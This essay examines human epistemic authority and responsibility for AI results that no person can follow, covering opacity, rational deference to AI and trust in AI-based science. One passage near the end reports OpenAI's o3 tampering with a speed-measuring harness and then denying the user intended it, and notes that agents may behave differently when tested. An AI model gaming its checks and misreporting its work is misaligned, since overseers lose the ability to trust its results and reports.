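# Human Epistemic Authority and Responsibility for AI Results Beyond Human Comprehension

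## Results that people can use but cannot follow

Human epistemic authority over AI, a subject on the border between the philosophy of science and AI governance, concerns who decides what to believe, and who answers for that decision, when an AI system produces a result that no person can work through. A source has epistemic authority when its word gives people reason to believe a claim without working it out for themselves. Doctors, reference books and colleagues in other fields have always had some of this authority. AI systems are now acquiring it too, because they produce proofs, molecular structures and experimental designs that pass the available checks even though their users cannot retrace the reasoning. Mathematicians met this problem in the autumn of 2026. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* recounts that OpenAI reported a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes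 equations of fluid flow, and that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic then announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

To follow a result here means to comprehend it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, define comprehension as people's ability to explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. They point out that a mathematician may check every line of a proof and learn that the theorem holds without learning why, which falls short of comprehension.

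### Opacity

Philosophers had a term for this lack of access before the present AI systems existed. In 2004, Paul Humphreys called the path from a computer simulation's initial state to its final state "epistemically opaque", because people cannot inspect and verify most of the steps in a simulation of, for example, the climate. He gave a general definition in 2009, which San Pedro examines clause by clause in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process (roughly, those that bear on whether its output is justified). The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

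Opacity depends on both the knower, X, and the time, t. A student may find a statistical program opaque in October and transparent by spring. Study cannot remove essential opacity, because it depends on the limits of the knower's mind rather than on what the knower has learned so far. Humphreys thought that most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, since no person or group could in practice reproduce computations so fast and so complex. A creature with a quicker mind might find the same computation transparent. San Pedro adds that opacity comes in degrees, and that the knower's nature sets a minimum that no amount of work can reduce.

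In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that the phrase "epistemically relevant elements" creates a dilemma. If the elements of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the model at each moment, a scientist can know a good deal about all of them from the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of the justification, which Beisbart takes to mean checking them by hand. He finds this still too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. His definition suits AI results better than the older one, because someone can check a result completely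 and still have no idea why it came out as it did.

Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, criticizes a different part of Humphreys's account. He argues that the opacity of some simulations and machine-learning processes does not arise from any limitation of the knower. If he is right, we cannot assume that a cleverer person could always understand them.

Opacity is also much older than computers. Crooked Timber (2026) observes that for a very long time people used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms in nature and in the mind when they could see the beginning and end but not the middle. Most of what goes on in our own brains is hidden from us in the same way.

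### Four different obstacles

A neural network that predicts protein structures takes in the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns positions for its atoms. Nobody can retrace the arithmetic in between, but a biologist can look at the predicted structure, argue about it and compare it with a laboratory measurement. Humphreys's definition of opacity applies to the process, while the structure itself is no harder to comprehend than one determined by experiment.

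A result can also be hard to follow because of its length. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, which nobody could do by hand in a reasonable time. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that their proof was not *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians could not definitively check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations, only with a computer's help. People did understand the strategy of the proof and the program that did the checking, and Heidari and Mohseni give this as part of the reason mathematicians came to accept it.

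A result can also be too long for any one person to follow, even if a group can follow it together. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes mathematical papers with 20 authors, each of whom understands only part of the paper. He thinks this is fine, and it probably is, as long as there is someone to ask about any given page.

Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years, yet nobody fully knows how it works, as the computational biologist Matthew Carter notes in *The Legibility Problem*. Heidari and Mohseni add lithium and general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without fully understanding it. Doctors know from experience and trials that these treatments work. The explanations are missing because nobody has found them yet, not because they are too long to read or hidden in a machine,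 and ordinary pharmacology may one day supply them.

Finally, understanding a result may require concepts that people do not have. A surgeon in 1750 could have followed an instruction to boil his instruments, and fewer patients would have died, but he could not have explained why without the idea that microbes cause disease. Carter lists germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics as changes of this kind in human science, and expects AI systems to bring more of them, faster. People eventually acquired all of those concepts. The claim that some concepts are permanently beyond humans, as prime numbers are beyond dogs, is much stronger.

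The difference between a concept people lack and one they could never acquire matches the difference between ordinary and essential opacity. Writers on AI easily confuse the two. The University of Oxford's *Generative closed-loop AI*, a short note on a paper about autonomous research systems, raises the prospect of machines exploring solutions that are "inaccessible, or unintuitive, to human reasoning". But an unintuitive solution may still be one people can learn to understand, since quantum mechanics is unintuitive and universities teach it to undergraduates.

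### Has anyone met a result beyond human concepts?

It is hard to find a case that establishes that people cannot understand a result, and hard to say what evidence would. Someone who has not understood a result so far may only need another year.

A common example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a mistake and later recognised it as decisive. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) uses the move in an argument that defines understanding a move as breaking it into a chain of steps, each no more complex than a human mind can handle. If a strategy is algorithmically irreducible, meaning that no description of it is shorter than the strategy itself, no such chain exists. People could then confirm that the strategy wins without ever being able to understand how.

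The premises do not support the conclusion. Computers work by steps simple enough for a child to follow, so any computation can be broken down into such steps. An irreducible strategy lacks a short chain of them, which makes it a case of excessive length. A defender could reply that a billion trivial steps explain nothing without ideas that condense them into a few. That seems right, but if no shorter description exists, then no such ideas exist for anyone, so the machine has no concept that people are missing. No one has proved that the move against Lee was irreducible, and experts came to see its point, which is some evidence that it was not.

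AI-made proofs are better evidence, and so far they suggest that people struggle to follow such results because the proofs are long and poorly explained and readers have had too little time. The Riemann proof of November 2026 began as some 17 million lines of code. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that a team cut it to 76,000 lines in five days. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that by 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, had put its central argument into a six-page note. Another AI system took 49 pages to prove a weaker relative of the hypothesis. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says he can summarise that argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

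This evidence has limits. AI helped to shorten the Riemann proof and to prepare the long readable versions, which Root.cz notes had not yet had a full independent human review. More importantly, people had stated these theorems in advance and in their own terms, so the proofs are a poor guide to what would happen if an AI system also chose the questions and the concepts.

There may be no definite boundary between the results people can comprehend and those they cannot. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) treats human mathematics as a measure on all possible mathematics, which gives some statements more weight than others, and not as a territory with a border. On this view, a result could lie very far from anything people would have thought of without crossing a line where comprehension ends.

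In a one-page story in the journal *Nature*, Ted Chiang (2000) supposes that some science is beyond ordinary human comprehension. He writes as the editor of a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do the science and share their findings by "digital neural transfer". Ordinary people cannot take part, because the gene therapy works only on an embryo whose brain has not begun to form. This is essential opacity with a biological cause. Human scientists have turned to "hermeneutics", which means deciphering badly translated metahuman papers and taking metahuman devices apart to find out how they work. Experiments have confirmed one decipherment of decade-old work on the genetics of tissue compatibility. But to study a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert, the scientists use a portable neutrino detector that metahumans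 also made, and they cannot work out its operating principles. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, calls this way of doing science "oddly familiar".

### Knowing that, knowing why, and being able to use

Chess players have faced a milder version of this problem for years. Chess engines, programs that play far better than any human, evaluate positions on screen during broadcasts, and professionals use their analysis to prepare. Carter credits engines with making today's top grandmasters stronger than any earlier generation, but he says the best engines often play "too far past the human frontier" for anyone to understand fully. For a time, a human partner still helped. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. Carter writes that human partners stopped adding anything in 2017, when AlphaZero,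 a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, taught itself the game in under four hours and beat every opponent it faced.

Suppose a chess engine gives a quiet pawn move as best and rates White as clearly winning. The player knows *that* the move is good, on the engine's authority, and can use it by playing it. But she does not know *why* it is good, so when her opponent tries something she did not look up, two moves later, she has no plan. A player who knew why could carry on, tell which small change in the position would spoil the idea, and teach it to someone else. Philosophers disagree about what knowing why consists in, but people without it lack abilities like these.

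Relying on chess engines is unusually safe because the rules never change, nobody disputes the result of a game, and engines have played enough games to put their superiority beyond doubt. A new drug or physical theory offers much less assurance. Carter makes the related point that a stronger scientific system might change the concepts people use to describe the world, whereas a stronger chess engine cannot change how the pieces move. He also claims that people cannot use discoveries they cannot interpret. His own example of metformin is evidence against this claim, unless "interpret" only means knowing which drug to give to which patient.

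Heidari and Mohseni distinguish between a research community knowing that a result holds and knowing why it holds. A *verified finding* is a claim that someone has checked by methods the community accepts, such as independent replication or formal verification (in which a computer checks that each step of a proof follows). An *understood finding* is a verified finding that members of the community can also explain, defend and contest. Verification does not guarantee truth. A replicated result is robust, and a formally verified one follows from its axioms if the checker is sound and the formal statement means what people think it means. Heidari and Mohseni hold that people may still act on verified findings, provided that researchers disclose whether any human can explain the result, and that anyone who builds on an unexplained result discloses this too. To show what is lost without understanding,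 they imagine an oracle that returns a correct vaccine or proof on request but never explains it. They think people should use its answers, but nobody could say why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle stopped answering.

Understanding a result is not enough to put a person in charge of it, and for some purposes it may not be necessary. Chiang's scientists understand a fair amount of metahuman work but have no say in what the metahumans investigate next. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium cannot fully explain its effect, but she chooses the patient and the dose, watches for harm and can stop the treatment. A person might be able to use a result, check it, explain it, contest it or refuse it, and it remains to be settled which of these abilities being in charge requires.

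## When to believe a source one cannot check

A person who can neither check nor explain a result must still decide whether to believe it, and she can judge only its source. Whether a source has epistemic authority depends on the person considering it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger that makes this explicit. On this definition, a source is a recognised authority for a person, in a given domain and for a given goal such as gaining true beliefs, if she correctly believes that it is able and prepared to help her reach the goal, and if it has this ability because its position in the domain is much better than hers.

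A second-year medical student can be an authority on what a blood test measures for her grandfather, but not for her professor. She is not yet an expert for anyone. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. The minimum he sets is vague, but it does not depend on who is asking. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* adds that authority has a narrower scope than expertise. A heart specialist may be an expert on the heart and still have no authority on a particular rare defect.

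Reliability is a property of the source alone. A barometer that nobody can read may be reliable, but it gives nobody a reason to expect rain. Power also does not make a source worth believing. The Inquisition could make Galileo say that the earth stands still, but its threats were not evidence about the earth. If a hospital requires its doctors to follow a diagnostic program, the program has power over treatment whether or not its diagnoses deserve belief.

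### Zagzebski's case for letting the authority decide

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave the most discussed account of epistemic authority in 2012, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lackey (2018) sets out the account in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* in order to attack it. Zagzebski holds that an authority's word replaces a person's other reasons instead of adding to them as further evidence, which she and Raz call *preemption*. The person still has her old reasons, but she does not weigh them against what the authority says. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it, without balancing the law against being late or the cost of a fine. A reviewer of her book *Epistemic Authority* writes that this authority is also content-independent, meaning that if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe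 the opposite. The reviewer also notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

On this account, it is rational for a person to defer to an authority when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to gain a true belief and avoid a false one by believing the authority than by working the question out herself. In a second version of the test, she judges that the authority's belief is more likely to survive her own careful reflection than one she works out herself. Judging "conscientiously" means using her faculties as well as she can to get at the truth, but she can still misjudge a source.

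Raz bases his argument for preemption on track records. Suppose a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does on some range of questions, but she still makes up her own mind first and then adds some weight to the authority's side. When the extra weight changes her verdict, she does as well as the authority, but in the remaining cases she still makes more mistakes than the authority would. She would do better to defer every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, which on average makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

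Some who accept preemption reject this defence of it. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) argues that Raz's way of justifying political authority does not work for belief. One difference is that a traffic law can help drivers even if it is arbitrary, because they all follow the same rule, whereas an authority on facts helps only by being right.

### What the numbers support

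Suppose an AI system answers a type of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and a person 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, on average, both are right on 76 and both are wrong on 1. They disagree on the other 23, where the AI is right on 19 and the person on 4. So when they disagree, the AI is right about 83% of the time (19 / 23). If the person always defers to the AI, she is right 95% of the time. If she overrides it in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy falls to 87.5%.

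She can beat 95% only if something helps her identify the 4 disagreements in which she is right. Suppose she feels certain in 3 of those 4 and in only 1 of the 19 in which she is wrong. If she overrides the AI only when she feels certain, she gains 3 correct answers and loses 1, which raises her accuracy to 97%. But if she feels certain in 6 of the 19 instead of 1, she gains 3 and loses 6, and her accuracy falls to 92%. This policy beats 95% only if she is more than 4.75 times as likely to feel certain when she is right as when she is wrong. Many people probably don't know whether their certainty is that reliable.

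These figures support deferring to the AI as a rule, but not ignoring one's own opinion. When the two disagree, the person should accept the AI's answer with about 83% confidence. When they agree, she can be almost 99% confident (76 cases in 77). If she put her own judgement aside, she would be 95% confident either way, which is too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. For a doctor deciding whether to order another test, a 17% chance of error is very different from a 5% chance. Other people's opinions matter too. If three people, each right 80% of the time and independent of one another and of the AI, give the same answer against it, the odds are 64 to 19 that the people are right.

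Independence is a strong assumption, since a person and an AI system may have learned the same error from the same textbooks. The table keeps the accuracies at 95% and 80% and varies only how much the mistakes overlap.

| Overlap of mistakes | AI right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 80% | 100% |
| Independent | 83% | 98.7% |
| Person also wrong on 3 in 5 of the AI's mistakes | 89% | 96.3% |
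| Person wrong whenever the AI is wrong | 100% | 94.1% |

In every row, the AI is right in most of the disagreements. This is always true of the more accurate source on yes-or-no questions, because the disagreements in which it is right outnumber those in which it is wrong by exactly the gap in accuracy, here 15 in every 100 questions. Overlapping mistakes mainly make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, a shared answer is slightly less likely to be right than the AI's answers in general, so a human's agreement gives no added reason to trust the AI's answer.

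Whether the 95% applies to the question at hand matters more. Suppose nine questions in ten are routine, and the AI gets 99% of those right but only 59% of the unusual ones. Its average is still 95%. If the person is right 80% of the time on both kinds, then when they disagree on an unusual question, the AI is right only about 26% of the time. If she could recognise the unusual questions, answer those herself and defer to the AI on the rest, she would be right 97.1% of the time overall. If she cannot tell which kind she faces, she should defer to the AI.

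Sometimes nobody knows how accurate the AI is on a kind of question. If a person thinks its accuracy is equally likely to be 95% or 60%, she should estimate a 77.5% chance that it answers a single question correctly. She does slightly better to rely on her own judgment, which is right 80% of the time.

But on results beyond human comprehension, her own accuracy will rarely be anywhere near 80%. A person with no idea whether a theorem is true can only guess, so a source that is right 51% of the time would do better than she does. Zagzebski's condition about avoiding false beliefs helps here, because she could also avoid them by forming no belief. But then she needs to know how reliable a source must be before she does better to believe it than to withhold judgement, and she cannot learn that by comparing the source with herself.

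### Evidence, advice and understanding

Lackey rejects preemption. She thinks people should always treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh with the rest, as jurors do when both sides in a trial call experts. Preemption, she argues, would make it rational for a cult member to believe the cult's leader, since the cult has shaped the reflection its members use to judge him. It also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. And a person who comes to reject an authority she relied on has nothing to fall back on, because she stopped collecting evidence of her own.

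The sharpest exchange concerns absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She argues that the patient trusts the physician less than her own belief that this is too many, so the physician stops being an authority for her. Lackey objects that the advice strikes the patient as absurd only because of what she already knew about pills. Preemption was supposed to exclude that knowledge, so the patient is weighing evidence after all. Zagzebski could let people use their own knowledge to decide *whether* a source is an authority, but not to second-guess it afterwards. However, getting a bad answer is one of the main ways people find out that a source is bad.

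Lackey also has two replies to Raz. The first is that a person could keep her own reasons and still follow the authority every time, by giving its word enough weight to outweigh them, and her track record would be exactly the same as if she had discarded them. This seems right, and going by the figures above, she would also have a better idea of how confident to be. The second reply is that some policies beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when one is certain, or knows, that it is wrong. Overriding the authority only when one *knows* it is wrong cannot reduce accuracy, since nobody can know something false. But people cannot always distinguish knowing from feeling certain, and overriding whenever one feels certain can lower accuracy, as in the 92% case. *Facing Epistemic Authorities* takes the other side on this point, arguing that unrestricted use of one's own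 critical thinking is a mistaken standard.

Dormandy's *Epistemic Authority* (2017) focuses on cases where a person already has good reasons to believe what the authority tells her. A belief's justification depends partly on the reasons the person actually bases it on. If she sets her own reasons aside, her belief is less justified than it could be, so Dormandy would let her base it on them as well as on the authority's word. The rise from 95% to almost 99% when the two sources agree illustrates this numerically.

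Lange applies to AI the "total evidence" view, on which an authority's word is one reason among others. A user should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Otherwise she should defer. This is closer to preemption than the view's name suggests, since in ordinary cases the user does what the AI recommends. The last condition is hard to apply to a result that nobody can follow, because the user cannot see what the system took into account. The first is easier to apply, and it addresses the problem of unusual questions.

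Lange worries that AI makes excessive deference more tempting, because an opaque system with a good record looks infallible and shows no hesitation or accessible reasoning when it goes wrong. That describes an image classifier better than a chatbot, which often expresses doubt and gives reasons, though these may be unreliable. Tsai and Ku (2024) propose in *Why AI may undermine phronesis and what to do about it* that people exercise their own reason as much as possible while heeding a superintelligent system's output whenever possible. That would at least keep people practised enough to notice some failures.

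Jäger's objection is about what authorities are for. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian", after the philosopher of absolute political authority, and argues that it has problematic results. *The social fabric of understanding* develops the alternative that people often consult an authority because their beliefs no longer fit together, and that a good authority helps them make those beliefs fit again and so understand the subject better. An AI system that returns a correct but unintelligible proof does not do this. But Jäger defines authority relative to a goal, so the same system can be an authority for someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true without being one for someone who wants to know why it is true.

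Lackey gives an example where this difference matters. Matilda, a cancer specialist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a competent colleague who had time to tell her only the diagnosis. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is correct. Lackey still thinks she should not assert it as an expert, because she cannot answer the patient's questions. A doctor who passes on the result of an unexplained AI system is in the same position, and she may also have no colleague to ask afterwards.

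### Choosing between sources when nobody is an expert

So far the person has known how good her source is. Usually she has to find out, and by definition she cannot check its answers against her own knowledge of the subject. John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, pointing out that she may lack the expert's reasons for a claim and still have her own reasons to think the expert has good ones. He lists five kinds of evidence she can use: the arguments that rival experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

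A novice usually cannot assess the premises of an expert's argument, so hearing it helps her less than one might expect. Goldman suggests that she can still notice whether one expert keeps rebutting the other's objections while the other offers no rebuttals, though he warns that quickness and polish may only show that someone is a practised debater. This warning applies more strongly to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right. If no human is an expert on the matter, nobody else can tell her which rebuttals were good.

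Agreement among AI systems is easy to obtain, and Goldman's analysis shows when it is worthless as evidence. A novice who learns that a source believes a claim should multiply her odds that the claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the source would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would believe it if it were false. For a source that is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, this ratio is 95/5, or 19. When a second source agrees, she should multiply again by that source's ratio, calculated *given that the first already believes the claim*. If the second source is equally accurate and independent of the first, its ratio is also 19, so the two together multiply her odds by 361. If it always copies the first, its ratio is 1 and its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, who add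 nothing to the guru's word however many there are.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that the second system agrees with the first 97% of the time when the first is right and repeats 60% of its mistakes. The combined ratio is only about 31. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle seems to hold for identical copies of one AI model that always give the same answer. Two models from different companies are a harder case, because they may have learned from much of the same text.

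Credentials depend on experts, who certify that trainees have mastered what the experts themselves know. If there are no human experts, the nearest equivalent is a test on questions with known answers, but a good score is weak evidence of reliability on questions unlike those in the test. The lack of experts affects evidence about interests much less, since finding out who paid for a study requires no knowledge of the subject. Goldman cites research on reports about new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies behind the mathematical announcements of autumn 2026 also sell AI systems, which is a reason to want outside checks but does not make the proofs wrong.

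Track records are the most useful of the five. A novice who cannot check a claim now may be able to check it easily later. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A patient can likewise see whether a treatment worked without knowing any medicine. Someone who is repeatedly right in advance, on questions with too many possible answers for lucky guessing, probably has knowledge that others lack. AI systems can earn authority in this way with no human expert involved, as chess engines have done.

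Some claims, however, never become obvious to the general public. To trust an AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, people would have to either check the proof independently or infer that it is correct from the system's record on other problems. That inference is weakest for the first result of its kind, which is also the result people most want to know about.

### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

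Rico Hauswald argues that an AI system can be an epistemic authority, as Bell (2026) reports in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. People usually defer to epistemic authorities, but Hauswald finds that they also defer to things that have no beliefs or do not give testimony. He therefore revises the concept of authority to require neither. Under the revised concept, an authority is roughly a source that is in a better position to provide knowledge, and an AI system that outperforms its users can meet that condition.

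The argument assumes that deferring to an instrument is enough like deferring to a person. One could object that a thermometer's authority belongs to the people who designed and calibrated it and know why it works. The engineers who train a neural network often cannot say why it gives a particular answer. But they can test how often it is right, and by Zagzebski's standard that is enough to make deference rational.

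Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) cannot be epistemic authorities, because they cannot take responsibility and nobody can hold them to account. This standard seems too strict. A sailor can have good reason to believe an old tide table without knowing whom to blame if it is wrong. Accountability matters when trusting a source means holding it to a commitment, but a source can give people reasons to believe things without being accountable.

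Bell objects instead that redefining "authority" to include AI systems does little to settle when people should rely on them. He is probably right about this, since a user needs to know how accurate a system is on her kind of question whether or not she calls it an authority. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so cannot literally testify, but he proposes to model them as if they were human testifiers and see which conclusions carry over.

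Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, are responding to the view that people have an obligation to rely on highly accurate AI systems. Their case against AI expertise comes from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the knower:

1. An epistemic expert must have a certain relation to understanding and must exercise intellectual abilities.
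2. AI systems do not have this relation and do not show these abilities.
3. So AI systems are not epistemic experts, however accurate they are.

Goldman's definition is a reason to doubt the first premise, since it requires true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions, but not understanding as such. *Experts*, a survey of definitions by another philosopher, describes a view on which an expert is simply someone who can help laypeople cognitively. But Matilda's case suggests that people expect an expert to answer questions and challenges, which is hard to do well without understanding the subject. The premise is therefore plausible for experts, but this doesn't show that AI systems cannot be authorities, because the medical student is an authority for her grandfather without being an expert. In the 2024 argument, the three philosophers allow AI systems, including large language models,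 a "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from the biomedical ethics institute at the University of Zurich.

The second premise was easier to defend in 2024. It fits a program that only labels scans. By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that people had failed to prove and had helped to turn an enormous proof into shorter, more readable ones. People normally take finding a new proof, seeing which parts of it are unnecessary and explaining the rest as signs of understanding. If understanding consists of abilities like these, the premise looks false for the strongest systems, or at least much too general. It may still hold if understanding also requires something like conscious insight or caring about the truth, but then no performance could count against it, and it gives a user little reason to doubt the system's answers.

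In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) leave open whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They define an epistemic AI agent by its behaviour. Such an agent pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge, does so without sustained human input, and changes what people know or believe. They would base trust in these agents on demonstrated competence, falsifiability and behaviour that meets standards of intellectual virtue. This seems the better approach for deciding what to believe, because a user can look for evidence of competence without first settling what understanding is.

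Ferrario and colleagues also propose an account based on the theory of distributed cognition, which treats some thinking as the joint work of people and their tools. They argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system her own forms a *hybrid* agent with it. The hybrid can be both an expert and an authority, and any obligation to rely on superior knowledge concerns the hybrid, not the machine. This account works well for a radiologist who knows when her software tends to fail. It is less clear how it applies when the person contributes nothing, as is now the case for human partners of chess engines. If neither the person nor the machine understands a result, Ferrario and colleagues need to explain how the two together could. The Riemann proof may have been such a result until mathematicians worked out its central argument.

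## Trust between scientists when one contributor is opaque

Scientists depend on sources they cannot check almost as much as laypeople do. Papers in particle physics can list thousands of authors, none of whom could vouch for all of the detectors, software, statistics and theory. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) opened the current debate about what this means for scientific knowledge. If no physicist has all the evidence for a result, either only the group knows it, or each member knows it partly by trusting the others. Hardwig held that a chain of people who believe one another must end with someone who has the evidence, since nobody can establish a claim just by finding out who believes it. In 1991 he called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". Koskinen (2023) uses this remark to raise a problem about AI in *We have no satisfactory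 social epistemology of AI-based science*.

### Trust and reliance

In this debate, trust means more than reliance, which is acting on the expectation that something will perform. The philosopher Annette Baier proposed in 1986 that people we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. A chemist relies on a thermometer and replaces it if it is off by two degrees. She also trusts the colleague who wrote down the readings. If he made them up, he has broken a commitment, and she can hold him to account.

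Scientists have to trust their colleagues as well as rely on them, because a colleague may fake data, cut corners or steal an idea. Colleagues also make value judgements on one another's behalf. A pathologist who counts doubtful cells as cancer will miss fewer tumours and raise more false alarms, and the rest of her team has to trust that she strikes an acceptable balance. Peer review, training and record-keeping reduce the need for trust but don't remove it, because someone still has to trust the reviewers.

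Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely. C. Thi Nguyen thinks a climber can trust a rope because she has stopped questioning whether it will hold. Koskinen replies that a scientist's feelings about an instrument are separate from her grounds for relying on it, and that only the grounds matter to her colleagues. In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) start from a similar distinction between trust among experts and reliance on instruments, and ask where large general-purpose AI models belong.

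### Koskinen's argument

1. Scientists have to accept contributions they cannot check, and this is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust someone who can take responsibility for each contribution.
2. An AI system cannot take responsibility, so nobody can trust it in this sense.
3. Nobody can fully understand how an essentially opaque AI system reaches its results, so no human can take full, informed responsibility for its workings either.
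4. So when scientists accept a claim because such a system produced it, there is nobody suitable for them to trust.

Ordinary instruments do not raise this problem, because their designers understand them and can answer for them. To show how an opaque system can go wrong, Koskinen describes a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues made in 2018. It looked like a colourful jumble to people, but when someone placed it in a scene, image classifiers labelled the photograph as a toaster. Although anyone can spot that mistake, a classifier could also make less obvious ones that its users would be unable to notice.

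The argument covers less of AI-based science than the paper's title suggests. Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests an idea and people then establish it by other means. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes DeepMind's work on knots, in which neural networks found patterns that suggested conjectures and mathematicians then proved them. Structural biologists use predictions from AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, as starting estimates when they work out a structure by experiment, according to the blog of the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project. People who can read a proof written by an AI system can also examine it without knowing how the system produced it. Koskinen's problem arises fully when the output is the evidence, for example when a classifier sorts two million galaxies and the astronomers publish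 the counts.

### Who could be held to account?

Mo argues that an AI system cannot be answerable in the way a colleague is. She grants that human explanations are unreliable too, but scientists who give bad ones lose their reputations and face sanctions and follow-up questions. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers may not describe how it reached its result. Some people would say that AI agents are only tools and that their users remain responsible, as they do for a centrifuge. Mo replies that an AI agent, unlike a centrifuge, can design and run experiments for days, making thousands of decisions that nobody looks at.

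She also cites a case from June 2025 that fits neither side of Baier's distinction well. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to speed up a program, had tampered with the software that measured its speed. When asked ten times whether the user intended this, o3 answered no every time. That looks more like cheating than like a thermometer malfunctioning. o3 is still not answerable, since nobody could sanction it in a way that mattered to it, but its behaviour makes relying on such a system riskier. Unlike a thermometer, an AI agent may behave differently because it is being tested and pass by interfering with the scoring, so a good test record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an instrument.

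If the system cannot answer for its results, perhaps its developers can. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks that Koskinen asks too much of them. He thinks developers can take responsibility for a system without fully understanding how it works inside, as long as they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. In his view, they often can. He also recommends trying simpler models that people can understand, which often do just as well on data with meaningful features. This is sensible for data such as a table of blood tests, but it may not help much with protein structures.

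One of Peters's examples is a three-year-old whose parents are liable for the damage he does, even though they cannot explain what goes on in his brain. The example doesn't show enough for Peters's argument, because parents who pay for a broken window do not give anyone a reason to believe the child's account of how it broke. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in a 2024 reply, which Peters quotes in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She wrote that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool but unable to take "informed epistemic responsibility" for it. That requires someone who can explain on request how the tool made its classifications.

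Peters's other example is harder for Koskinen to answer. Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking, so if taking responsibility for a conclusion meant knowing everything that led to it, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Koskinen's defence is that a scientist's justification is public and does not depend on what went on in her head. Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who justifies a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, mentioning her training on thousands of scans, and citing her past accuracy. Software can in principle provide all of this for an opaque classifier, using a map of the parts of the image that most affected its output instead of pointing to plaques.

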